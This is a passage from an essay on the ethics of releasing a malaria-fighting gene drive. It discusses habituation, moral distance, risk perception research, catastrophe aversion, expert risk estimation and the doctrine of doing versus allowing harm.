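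Habituation, the weakening of a response after repeated exposure, may also make recurring deaths seem less serious to people who do hear about them. The evidence for this effect is stronger for judgments of wrongdoing than for reactions to death tolls. In seven experiments with about 3,300 people, Daniel Effron (2022) found that participants judged an act less unethical if they had already read the same description of it. They also felt less upset by it, and the effect on their judgments was smaller when he told them to rely on reason rather than emotion. Hannah Stevens and colleagues (2021) studied Twitter during the first year of Covid-19 and found that posts became less anxious even as deaths rose. Some of that change may have been reasonable, because people were learning how dangerous the virus was to them.

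People probably get used to deaths that recur every year, but this has not been established, because no experiment has followed people who read the same malaria statistics year after year. This effect differs from the tendency to react less to each additional death as a toll grows, and from the belief that common problems are mild. A person could know that 634,000 is a large number and that malaria is deadly, and still be less moved the tenth time they read the figure. For someone used to the toll, a gene drive's benefit is also a reduction in a familiar number, while a disaster caused by the drive would be a new event.

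Repetition makes prevention more valuable, since an effective remedy for a recurring cause of death saves new people every year. A person who responds to malaria as if it were a single event of 634,000 deaths, or stops responding to it, leaves *T*, the number of years of benefit, out of the calculation.

### Does distance matter morally?

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer gave the best-known argument that distance doesn't matter morally. A person who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer explains this with the principle that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do so. The principle has no exception for distance, so it applies equally to a child dying of a preventable disease on another continent, whether or not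 anyone else is helping. According to a summary on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, when Singer puts this to students, they agree that other people's failure to act is no excuse for their own.

The two cases differ in many ways besides distance. The child in the pond is an identified person, the passer-by is the only one who can help, and the rescue happens once. Frances Kamm argues that to find out whether distance matters, we need two cases that are alike in every other way. In her first case, a traveller in a foreign country passes a pond where many children are drowning and can save one by putting $500 into a machine that triggers a rescue. In her second, the pond is in a distant part of the country and everything else is the same. Kamm judges that the traveller has a stronger duty in the first case.

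She explains the difference as a trade-off in which morality lets each of us give extra weight to our own lives and projects, and in return we owe special attention to what happens around us. She adds that a stronger duty nearby does not make the duty to distant people weak. Morality might require a large sacrifice to help someone nearby and a smaller but still substantial one to help someone far away.

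Kamm's argument relies on a view of her two cases that many people may not share, since Nagel and Waldmann found that distance made no difference to people's judgments when everything else was held constant. Even if she is right, her argument would not support an official who refuses the drive. It concerns how much one person must give up to help another, whereas the official is choosing between two groups of strangers, who bear the consequences of either choice. Kamm's reason for a traveller to keep $500 is not a reason to count a child with malaria for less than a possible victim of a disaster.

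The objection from repetition has more force against Singer. In a 2015 paper, the philosopher Travis Timmerman imagines Lisa, who passes hundreds of drowning children every day for the rest of her life. Each rescue costs her $200, so she will lose everything she has if she keeps saving them. Timmerman argues that it is permissible for Lisa, at least once, to let a child drown and do something for herself. If he is right, Singer's principle asks too much, because malaria deaths are much more like the drownings Lisa passes every day than like a single accident.

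This is a good argument for limiting what one donor must give. It is a much weaker argument for giving recurring deaths less weight, because the hundredth child Lisa finds drowning stands to lose as much as the first. It also gives her a reason to support anything that would drain the ponds. A gene drive is attractive for the same reason, since a successful one would keep saving children without requiring the same sacrifice every year.

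Many economists want to discount future lives saved at the same rate as money, which gives later deaths less weight. Cropper and colleagues call the economic argument for this sound. Suppose $5 million would save 1,000 children today at $5,000 each. Invested at 3% a year for 50 years, it would grow to about $22 million, enough to save nearly 4,400 children if the price stayed the same. If later lives counted fully and only money were discounted, a planner would always save more lives by waiting, and so would never save anyone.

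The example shows that money can earn interest, which is a reason to compare the costs of programmes carefully, but it doesn't show that a child who dies in 50 years loses less than a child who dies now. The official deciding about a gene drive can't invest the lives of this year's children to save more lives later. *Valuing future life and future lives* (Frederick, 2006) distinguishes discounting one's own future from discounting the welfare of other people who will be alive in the future. People are free to prefer their own pleasures sooner, but that gives them no authority over someone else's life. The values of *p* and *H* already reflect doubts about whether the disaster will happen or whether people will know how to stop it by then.

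### Putting citizens first

Governments have better reasons than private donors to favour their own citizens' lives. A health minister spends taxes that citizens had to pay, answers to them in elections and has promised to protect them. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 2005 that people who live under the same state owe one another special duties of justice, because the state imposes its laws on them in their name. He thought humanitarian duties to relieve extreme need are owed to everyone. David Miller defends a stronger priority for compatriots, based on shared national membership.

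The usual objection to giving citizens priority is that nobody chooses where to be born. A child in rural Burkina Faso did nothing to deserve a health service with less money than Belgium's, and the priority for citizens widens that gap. Robert Goodin (1988) offered a justification for the priority that also limits it. In his view, states divide up a duty that everyone owes to everyone, much as lifeguards are each assigned a stretch of beach. Lifeguards save more people this way than if they all tried to watch the whole beach. But if a stretch has no lifeguard, or one without a boat, the others have a duty to help its swimmers. With malaria funding at 38% of the need, several countries are in that position.

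Giving strong priority to its own citizens supports a government's policy in some decisions more than in others. In Tanzania or Burkina Faso, the children a gene drive would save are citizens, so this priority favours release, though it may also lead ministers to underrate the risks to neighbouring countries the mosquitoes would reach. A European government that declines to fund gene-drive research is deciding how to spend its own citizens' money, and national priority gives it some defence. If the same government campaigns for a worldwide moratorium, it is trying to stop other governments from protecting their own citizens. To justify that, it needs evidence that the drive could harm people outside the countries that choose it, which national priority does not provide.

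## Fear and neglect of unlikely disasters

An official who counts every death equally must still multiply the deaths in a possible disaster by its probability, and people do this badly when the probability is small. They may react to a one-in-a-thousand disaster almost as if it were certain, or dismiss it as impossible. Fear of the disaster could therefore lead someone to refuse a gene drive even if they care as much as its supporters do about children with malaria.

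### Dread and unfamiliarity

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, to rate 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, on nine scales. The scales included whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether scientists understand it, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. The scales formed two groups within which ratings tended to rise and fall together, so the researchers reduced them to two dimensions. Later studies called these dread, which is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and unknown risk, which is high for hazards that seem new, delayed and poorly understood.

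A gene drive would probably score high on both, because it would be hard to reverse once released, nobody has yet released one in the wild, and any damage might take years to appear. Malaria, by contrast, is old and well understood, and it kills people one at a time.

The pattern persisted when Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, put the same questions to 75 Americans, who ranked the 30 risks in nearly the same order as the Oregon group (a rank correlation of 0.83). The same two dimensions appeared again and accounted for 84% of the variation in the ratings. Participants were told to consider the risk of dying, but they rated the risk of nuclear power at 64 and that of motor vehicles, which kill more than 30,000 Americans a year, at 50.

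The same data contradict a simple version of the theory, in which people fear anything strange or catastrophic. Participants tended to see dreaded hazards as riskier and poorly understood ones as less risky. For example, they worried little about food colouring, which they thought was poorly understood, and a great deal about smoking, which they thought was well understood. They rated commercial aviation highest for killing many people at once, but gave it a perceived risk of 34, well below the 48 for motorcycles. With only 30 hazards and nine overlapping scales, the effect of any single scale is hard to isolate.

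The theory also describes groups better than individuals. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, had 382 people rate 24 hazards, including newer ones such as fake news. They found the two dimensions in the average ratings but only modest support for them in individual people's ratings. They also found that people who thought a hazard was very risky thought it brought little benefit. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated an experiment on whether information about a technology's risks changes opinions of its benefits, and again found a strong negative relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit.

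This matters for the break-even calculation because *p*, the probability of disaster, and *a*, the share of malaria deaths averted, are separate facts. Suppose the evidence supports a 1% chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people, and a drive that averts half of malaria deaths for ten years. The threshold for *p* is 3.2%, so the official should release the mosquitoes. If fear doubles the official's estimate of *p* to 2%, the decision stays the same. If fear instead halves the estimate of *a*, the threshold falls to 1.6%, which is still above 1%, and the decision again stays the same. If fear does both, the official refuses, because 2% is above 1.6%.

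### Probability neglect

Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome would be with little regard to how likely it is. In the best-known demonstration, *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked people what they would pay to avoid some chance of a $20 penalty or of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of the penalty and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the shock, the medians were $7 and $10, so making it 99 times as likely raised the payment by less than half.

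The legal scholar Cass Sunstein built a theory of regulation on this result. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argues that people who vividly picture a disaster lose sight of how unlikely it is. He cites a study in which people would pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for insurance against all causes, which includes terrorism. In his own experiment on arsenic in drinking water, the probability of dying of cancer had less effect on how much people would pay for cleaner water when he described the cancer in gripping terms. An official who reacted to a gene-drive disaster as Rottenstreich and Hsee's participants reacted to the shock would give a 1% chance about 70% of the weight of near certainty, and would refuse the drive at practically any probability of disaster.

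Sunstein adds that hope has the same effect, which is partly why lotteries sell. An official who pictures Africa without malaria may forget to ask how likely the drive is to work.

The evidence for extreme neglect is weaker than its fame suggests. Rottenstreich and Hsee also asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the chance of getting either was 1%, 70% chose the kiss, compared with 35% when either prize was certain. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* lists one replication of this experiment, with 7,218 participants, which failed. In it, 47% chose the kiss at 1% and 51% when it was certain. The replication did not repeat the shock experiment, but its failure is a reason not to rely on that experiment alone.

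Experiments that compare the same person's choices across different situations have given more consistent results. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, asked 40 students how much they would pay to avoid side effects of a drug, such as insomnia or memory loss. The students then made choices between two drugs with different side effects and different chances of causing them, and between two gambles in which they might lose the sums they had named. They picked the option with the better expected value in 61% of the choices about money but only 49% of the choices about drugs. Their preference reversed between the two versions 46% of the time. Many seem to have picked the drug with the milder side effect and ignored how likely it was.

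Philips, Pachur and colleagues, in *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?*, found the same gap among 153 Belgian students, and hurrying them did not widen it. Limited mental capacity therefore doesn't seem to be the cause, so giving officials more time might not close the gap. Who bears the risk may matter more. Makani, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *A pandemic-related affect gap in risky decisions for self and others*, studied 437 people early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Participants again followed expected value less closely for experiences, such as being unable to gather in groups, than for equivalent sums of money. But in the experiment that compared choosing for oneself with choosing for another person, they followed it more closely when choosing for the other person. This is mildly encouraging, since officials mostly choose for others.

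People may also exaggerate small probabilities rather than ignore them. In 1992 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated how much weight people give to probabilities when they gamble with money. By their formula for losses, a 1% chance gets about 4% of the weight of a certain loss, and a 0.1% chance gets about 0.8%. An official who weighted the disaster this way and took the drive's benefits as certain would refuse the drive if the probability exceeded about 0.7%, instead of 3.2%. This large error towards caution still cannot explain a refusal at 0.1%.

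### Unknown odds

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. One has 50 of each colour, and nobody knows the mixture in the other. A person wins a prize by drawing a ball of a chosen colour. Most people would rather draw from the urn with the known mixture, whichever colour wins. Someone who prefers it when red wins seems to think that the other urn has fewer than 50 red balls. But that urn would then have more than 50 black balls, so they should prefer it when black wins. No single estimate of the odds fits both choices. This preference for known odds is called ambiguity aversion.

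Ambiguity aversion doesn't appear in every situation. In experiments by Craig Fox and Tversky in 1995, people who saw both urns valued the one with known odds more highly, but the difference nearly disappeared when separate groups each saw only one urn. A 2015 review by Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen found that people tend to avoid unknown odds when they face likely gains or unlikely losses, and often prefer them when they face unlikely gains or likely losses. Ambiguity aversion should be strong for a gene-drive disaster, because it would be an unlikely loss and people compare its unknown odds with a measured toll.

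Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, objected in 1961 that a person can remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on. The chance of winning from the unknown urn is then 50%, whatever it contains. This works for the urns because the person can bet on either colour. A government deciding whether to release a gene drive can't choose to bet that it will cause a disaster, so it can't make the unknown odds cancel out.

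Suspicion about missing evidence is a better reason for caution. If developers decide which results to publish, the unpublished ones are more likely to be bad than good. A regulator should then raise its estimate of *p*, but after that it has no reason to penalise the same uncertainty again.

### Road deaths after September 2001

Avoiding a dreaded risk can expose people to an ordinary one. After hijackers killed 246 passengers and crew on four aircraft on 11 September 2001, millions of Americans stopped flying for a time, and some drove instead. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, estimated the resulting deaths by comparing fatal crashes in each of the next twelve months with the average for the same month in 1996 to 2000, allowing for a small rise that had begun before the attacks. He found 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected, which implies about 1,595 additional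 deaths, six times the number killed aboard the planes. The extra driving was greatest on rural interstate highways, where people make long journeys, and both the driving and the crashes returned to normal after a year.

Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019) describe a dispute over the estimate in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*. Jenny Su and colleagues noted in 2009 that American driving had grown by an average of 2.91% a year since 1970, so the increase of about 2.9% in the last three months of 2001 was ordinary. They found a significant rise in road deaths only in the Northeast, and attributed it to stress rather than a switch from flying. Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with figures for each state. Monthly driving per person had risen by 27.2 miles, compared with 9.9 in the same months of earlier years. Deaths rose most in the states where driving rose most,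 not in those closest to New York.

The reply makes it likely that fear of flying killed people on the roads, but the number of deaths is uncertain. An extra 1,595 deaths would be only about 4% of a normal year's total, and estimates for the last three months of 2001 alone range from 353 to 1,018, depending on the baseline.

Fear of terrorism had different effects elsewhere. After the bombing of commuter trains in Madrid in 2004, Spaniards travelled less by train for two months, but road traffic and road deaths also fell. After the London bombings of July 2005, Ayton and colleagues found 7.1% fewer journeys on the Underground than expected and 10.6% more by bicycle. Cyclists suffered 214 more casualties than expected in the second half of the year, but car casualties did not increase. Driving in central London is expensive, so few frightened passengers could switch to it. The harm from avoiding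 trains depends on what people do instead, but if people refuse a gene drive, malaria goes on killing even if they do nothing else.

### When unlikely disasters seem impossible

People also underestimate unlikely disasters, most often because they have never seen one. Someone who lives 70 years has a 93% chance of never seeing a disaster that has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which Tversky and Kahneman called the availability heuristic. Sunstein recounts that people who live on flood plains are far less likely to buy flood insurance if there has been no recent flood, and that purchases of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and then decline steadily. For a disaster without precedent, people have no examples to recall except those from films or novels.

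The owner of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant made this kind of mistake. In 2008 the company calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, which had defences designed for about 6 metres. Managers treated the result as hypothetical. In March 2011 a wave of about 14 metres flooded the backup generators, and three reactors melted down.

How people learn about a risk also affects their choices. In 2004 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues offered people a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned the odds by pressing buttons that showed sample results. The main reason is that small samples often miss rare events. Someone who samples an option ten times has a 35% chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs one time in ten. A 2018 analysis of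 many such experiments, led by Dirk Wulff, confirmed the gap but found that it was much smaller on average, about 10 percentage points.

Specialists and the public may disagree partly because they learn about risks in different ways. Researchers who have bred modified mosquitoes for years without an accident learn about the risk from experience, while most other people learn about it from descriptions. As a result, specialists could be too relaxed and the public too alarmed, though nobody has tested this for gene drives.

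Even people who know the odds may treat a tiny probability as zero. In a laboratory experiment published in 1993, Gary McClelland and colleagues had people bid for insurance against losing money. When the chance of a loss was very small, some bid nothing and others bid several times the expected loss, with few in between. An average can therefore look like moderate public worry when the public is divided between people who ignore the risk and people who exaggerate it.

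An official who treats any probability below 1% as zero will do no harm if the worst case is 100 million deaths, because the break-even probability is 3.2%. If the disaster could kill everyone, the same official would ignore a 0.5% risk, more than twelve times the break-even probability of 0.04%. Rounding down is most dangerous for disasters with the least precedent. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener has called this the "tragedy of the uncommons". He argues that the public worries more than experts about unusual risks it can picture, but less than experts about extremely rare ones it can't.

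### Are 1,000 deaths at once worse than 1,000 separate deaths?

Catastrophe aversion means counting many deaths in one event as worse than the same number in separate events. Some governments build it into their rules. Dutch guidelines for hazardous installations have accepted a yearly chance of one in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten or more people, but only one in 10 million for an accident that kills 100 or more, so an accident ten times as deadly must be 100 times as rare.

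Surveys give little support to such rules. Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes (1995) studied how the British public valued safety on the London Underground and on the roads. People valued preventing an Underground death about 50% more, mainly because passengers have little control over the danger. They gave no significant extra weight to deaths in large accidents. In 2010 Christoph Rheinberger asked ordinary people and hazard experts to evaluate prospects involving between 1 and 100 deaths, and neither group showed aversion to the larger accidents. Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich reviewed the wider literature in 2017 and found no consistent evidence of catastrophe aversion, as answers varied with the wording and the setting. Most of these studies concern accidents that kill no more than a few hundred people, so they provide little evidence about disasters that kill millions.

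Even slight catastrophe aversion greatly lowers the break-even probability in the gene-drive calculation. Suppose that a disaster with *N* deaths counts as *N*^*c* separate deaths, where *c* is 1 if every death counts equally, and that malaria deaths occur separately. If *c* is 1.1, the break-even probability for 100 million deaths falls from 3.2% to 0.5%. If *c* is 1.5, it falls to about three in a million. If *c* is 2, as the Dutch rule implies, it falls to about three in ten billion, a standard that hardly any new technology could meet.

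Such weights also have consequences that few people would accept. With *c* at 1.5, one disaster that kills 10,000 people counts as 1 million deaths. A hundred accidents that each kill 464 people together count as slightly less, so the official would rather let 46,400 people die in separate accidents than 10,000 in one disaster.

Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, showed in 1980 that catastrophe aversion also conflicts with fairness. Suppose one policy will certainly kill a particular person out of 100, while another gives each of the 100 an independent 1% risk of death. On average, one person dies under either policy. Most people think it is fairer to share the risk, but a consistently catastrophe-averse person would choose the certain death, because sharing the risk means that several people might die together.

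### How bad is human extinction?

The hardest case for equal weights is a disaster that kills everybody. Derek Parfit asked readers in 1984 to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills 100%. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war would prevent all future generations from existing.

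Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) put a version of the question to people in Britain and the United States, with 80% dying in the smaller catastrophe. Most participants thought extinction would be bad and ranked it as the worst outcome, but fewer than a quarter thought the difference between 80% and 100% dying was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying. Nearly half thought so when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them. The original answers seem to have come largely from sympathy for the victims, and the smaller catastrophe has four-fifths as many victims as extinction. About half judged the step to extinction greater when told to consider the long-term consequences, and a large majority did when told that humanity would otherwise have a very good future.

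These results don't prove that the public doesn't care about future generations, since the answers changed so much once people considered those generations. The later answers shouldn't be treated as people's true views either, because respondents were told that the future will be wonderful, which nobody knows.

In a later study, Matthew Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that the median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be about 30% before preventing it became society's highest priority. A 5% chance of 8 billion deaths amounts to 400 million expected deaths, while malaria would kill about 63 million people in a century at the present rate. By their own figures, people should care far more about extinction than they do. But they may not really believe the 5%. In a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute, Americans' median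 estimate of extinction risk fell from several percent to less than one in a million when the question used odds and gave examples of rare events. A government could not use estimates that change this much with the format of the question.

### Reasons to give a catastrophe extra weight

Some reasons for fearing a catastrophe are further harms that belong in the calculation, and the clearest example is the destruction of institutions. The Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which began in 2013, killed about 11,300 people. It also closed clinics, killed health workers and frightened patients away. Alyssa Parpia and colleagues estimated in 2016 that if half of normal health care was lost, the epidemic caused about 10,600 more deaths from malaria, HIV and tuberculosis. By that estimate, counting only Ebola deaths would miss nearly half of the total. If a gene-drive disaster killed 100 million people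 directly and as many again by wrecking health services, *H* would be 200 million and the break-even probability would fall from 3.2% to 1.6%.

Indirect harms should be counted for known deaths as well as for possible disasters. Malaria fills hospital beds, keeps children out of school and makes poor countries poorer, so reducing it would also prevent deaths from other causes. An official who counts the indirect harms of the disaster but not those of malaria biases the comparison toward preventing the disaster.

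For anyone who counts future people, their loss also belongs in the calculation, but only if the disaster is permanent. It therefore doesn't justify giving extra weight to every large disaster.

People often give irreversible harms extra weight too, but every death is irreversible. A permanently damaged ecosystem is different because it keeps causing harm, and *H* should include that continuing harm. If a disaster killed 1 million people a year and nobody could stop it, it would kill 100 million in a century, and *H* should be 100 million. Giving each of those deaths extra weight because the damage is irreversible would then count the irreversibility twice.

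Public fear and grief are real harms as well. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 probably killed nobody, yet it cost the American nuclear industry a great deal and frightened thousands of people into leaving home. Slovic and colleagues argued in 1984 that such an accident matters as a signal, because it suggests that experts have misunderstood a technology. The signal may justify an urgent investigation and a higher estimate of *p*, but it doesn't make any deaths from such an accident worse.

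Once an official has counted all these harms, the only remaining reason to give the deaths extra weight is that the victims die together. An official who did so would count the same deaths more heavily without identifying anyone who loses more, and neither the surveys nor the consequences of such weights support this.

### How experts estimate unprecedented risks

There are no past gene-drive disasters to count, so any estimate of *p* has to come from another method. Engineers often break an accident into steps and multiply their probabilities. If a pump fails once in 1,000 uses and so does its backup, both should fail once in a million uses, provided that the failures are independent. If a flood can disable both pumps, the failures are not independent, and the estimate could be up to 1,000 times too low.

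In 1975 the US government's Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor each year. At that rate, the roughly 14,500 reactor-years that the world's commercial reactors had run by the end of 2011 would have produced, on average, a little less than one meltdown. There had been five, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The comparison is rough, because the study covered only two American designs and the three Fukushima meltdowns had one cause. Still, the engineers had most trouble with causes that disable several safeguards at once, and those matter most for systemic risks.

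When analysts have no model, they ask experts for probabilities, a method called expert elicitation. In the version developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, each expert gives a range meant to contain the true answer, for example, 90% of the time. The experts do this for the unknown quantity and for a set of test questions whose answers the analyst knows. The analyst gives more weight to experts whose ranges are narrow and contain the true answers about as often as intended. Tests on dozens of past elicitations suggest that the weighted estimates are usually better than simple averages. But the test questions concern things that can be measured, and an expert who does well on them may be no better than the others at predicting an event that has never happened.

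Experts' interests also affect their estimates of risk. When the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, he found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. The shuttles flew 135 times and two were lost.

Discussion doesn't always lead experts to agree. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, 80 specialists in catastrophic risks and 89 forecasters with excellent records on shorter-term questions spent months trying to persuade one another. At the end, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median forecaster put it at 1%. Nobody yet knows which group was more accurate.

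Past experience can sometimes set an upper limit on risk. If something has happened *n* times without a disaster, statisticians can be 95% confident that the risk each time is below about 3/*n*. Showing this way that a gene drive's risk is below 3.2% would take about 95 comparable releases without a disaster, and showing that it is below 0.04% would take about 7,500. Biologists have deliberately released insects into new countries more than 6,000 times to control pests, and none of these releases caused deaths on anything like the scale of malaria. Supporters of gene drives can cite that record, but critics can answer that none of those insects carried a gene built to spread through a whole species, and the calculation can't show whether the releases are comparable.

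A very low estimate is also only as reliable as the argument behind it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that the probability of a disaster is its probability if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound, plus its probability if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that the argument is flawed. Suppose risk assessors conclude that a drive has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. If there is a 1% chance that they have made a serious mistake, and a 1% chance of disaster if they have, the total probability is about one in 10,000, a hundred times their estimate.

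Critics who say that the assessors have missed something are therefore right to distrust the one-in-a-million estimate, but they need much more than distrust to justify a refusal. A critic who thinks there is an even chance that the assessment is badly wrong would also have to believe that, if it is, a disaster killing 100 million people is more than 6% likely. For a disaster that kills everyone, the threshold is only 0.08%, and no method described here can establish or rule out a probability that small.

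## Causing deaths and allowing them

An official who calmly estimates the risk of a gene-drive disaster at 0.1% may still refuse to release the mosquitoes. The official might say that a release would make the government responsible for everyone who died in the disaster, whereas the government does not cause children's deaths from malaria. Psychologists use the term "omission bias" for the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. The word "bias" implies that this judgment is a mistake, but many moral philosophers defend a version of it.

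### Reluctance to vaccinate

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 of every 10,000 young children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but might itself kill some children. Participants gave the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate their own one-year-old, and the highest at which they would support a law requiring vaccination. Someone who wanted as few children as possible to die would accept any rate below 10 per 10,000. The 20 participants accepted 5.5 on average for their own child and 5.75 for the law, so they were about as cautious for the public as for their families.

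Participants in Ritov and Baron's study tolerated more deaths, about 7 in 10,000, when the vaccine was harmless but sometimes failed to protect a child from the flu. By the same logic, people may more readily forgive a gene drive that stops working than one that does new damage, even if the number of deaths is the same. Participants tolerated fewer deaths, between 3 and 5, when they learned that only some children were vulnerable to the side effects and that no available test could identify them, although the overall risk had not changed. Ritov and Baron think people want to wait for missing information even when nobody can supply it.

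The average answer about the law implies that a death from the vaccine weighs about 1.7 times as much as a death from the flu. If an official weighed deaths from a gene drive the same way, the break-even probability of a disaster that kills 100 million people would fall from 3.2% to 1.8%. To justify refusing the gene drive when that probability is 0.1%, the official would have to count a caused death 32 times as heavily as an allowed one.

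Forty people said how deadly a flu must be to justify a vaccine that kills 10 children in 100,000. Their average answer was 2,584 deaths per 100,000, about 258 times the vaccine's death rate. When the vaccine killed 1,000 in 100,000, the ratio was 11. A few enormous answers can dominate averages like these, so neither ratio is a reliable measure of how people weigh deaths. Ritov and Baron also reported that most participants in their studies showed no bias, but they argued that a substantial minority can still influence policy.

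Critics have questioned whether the vaccine studies show a bias at all. Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, gave 103 students and 192 other adults a choice in which the vaccine and the disease were equally risky, and a clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate. Their choices depended mainly on which bad outcome they expected to regret more, which led some to vaccinate and others not to. Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, replied with new data that again showed the bias, though some participants had the opposite bias and preferred to act. They concluded that people object mostly to causing harm directly, and less to acting as such. A fatal vaccine reaction directly kills the child who was vaccinated, but a gene drive would cause deaths through a long chain of ecological events, so it may provoke a weaker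 reaction.

Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated a classic experiment with 313 Americans. In one story, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the salad dressing. He either recommends the dressing or says nothing while the opponent orders it. Participants who read about the recommendation judged the player more immoral, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations, and more responsible, by 0.40 to 0.53. They also saw the recommendation as more intentional. This is solid evidence about moral judgment, but the player, unlike a health minister choosing between two risks, wants someone to fall ill.

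*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, reports an average omission bias of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). An effect of that size means that about two-thirds of people judging a harmful act are harsher than the average person judging an equally harmful omission. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions, and there were some signs that journals had favoured positive results. Omission bias is therefore probably real and moderate in size, and it probably affects how people judge a minister's choice more than what they would choose in the minister's place.

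### Foot's and Quinn's arguments

The doctrine of doing and allowing holds that causing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (2002) notes that, if the doctrine is false, nobody should object to bombing innocent civilians when that would minimise deaths in a war, but there should also be an outcry at our failure to prevent millions of children from dying of malnutrition and measles.

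Philippa Foot supported the doctrine with a pair of cases. In one, rescuers hurrying to save five people from drowning must leave behind one person who is drowning elsewhere. In the other, the rescuers can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road. One person dies and five live in both cases, but most people think only the first rescue is permissible. Foot's explanation has four steps:

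1. People have negative rights, which are rights that others not interfere with them, and positive rights, which are rights to help.
2. Someone who starts or sustains the events that lead to a harm interferes with the victim. Someone who fails to stop events already under way does not interfere, though they may deny the victim help.
3. Other things being equal, interfering with people needs a stronger justification than failing to help them.
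4. Causing harm therefore needs a stronger justification than allowing it.

The second step requires a way to tell which behaviour is part of the events that lead to a harm. Woollard (2008), in *Doing and allowing, threats and sequences*, defends Foot's account against several objections but calls it incomplete on this point. The moral conclusion depends mostly on the third step, which Foot's cases illustrate without explaining why it is true. Ritov and Baron object that such arguments rely on intuition when the reliability of intuition is what is in dispute.

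Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, offered a reason for giving negative rights priority:

1. A person's body and life belong to that person, not to the community.
2. Something belongs to a person only if their say over it prevails in at least some cases where other people would gain more by overriding it.
3. If rights to help were as strong as rights against interference, others could kill a person whenever doing so would save two more. The person's say over their own life would then never prevail against a greater benefit to others.
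4. Rights against interference must therefore be stronger than rights to help.

This priority does not have to be absolute, so under Quinn's argument, causing one death might be justified if it saved enough people. His argument also explains why a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient for organs that would save five others.

A critic can reply that a child who dies of malaria has lost control of their life as completely as a murder victim. Quinn's defender would have to say that rights are claims against other people, and that a parasite violates nobody's rights. Jonathan Bennett attacked the distinction between causing and allowing harm. On his analysis, someone causes a harm if most of the ways they could have moved would have avoided it, and allows it if most would not have. He thought the number of available movements obviously has no moral importance. His argument is strong against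 the distinction as he defines it, but it doesn't address Quinn's argument, which is about who has authority over a person's life.

Ritov and Baron's best argument concerns choices where nobody knows who will die. Suppose an official must either kill five people or let ten die, with the victims drawn at random from the same population either way. Everyone in the population is twice as likely to die if the official does nothing, so everyone would prefer the official to act. Quinn's premises do not support doing nothing here, because respecting people's say over their own lives means doing what they would all choose. Some officials may still refuse to act because they would feel worse about causing five deaths than about allowing ten, but Ritov and Baron call this a kind of selfishness, since the official avoids regret by letting more people die.

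A gene drive fits this argument only in part, because many of the people at risk from a disaster are in no danger from malaria. Quinn's argument still gives these people some protection.

### When a government decides

A government's special duty to its own citizens strengthens their claim to its help. A lifeguard who watches a child drown does something much worse than a passer-by who can't swim well, because the lifeguard has accepted a duty to rescue. In Foot's terms, the child has a strong positive right, and other things are no longer equal. The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule went further in a 2005 article on capital punishment, arguing that the distinction between acts and omissions makes little sense for governments, which always choose between one policy and another.

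A ministry that leaves an application unanswered has made a decision and should be held responsible for the results. But it doesn't follow that a government may cause deaths as freely as it allows them. A health service that killed healthy patients for their organs would commit a terrible wrong even if it saved more people than it killed.

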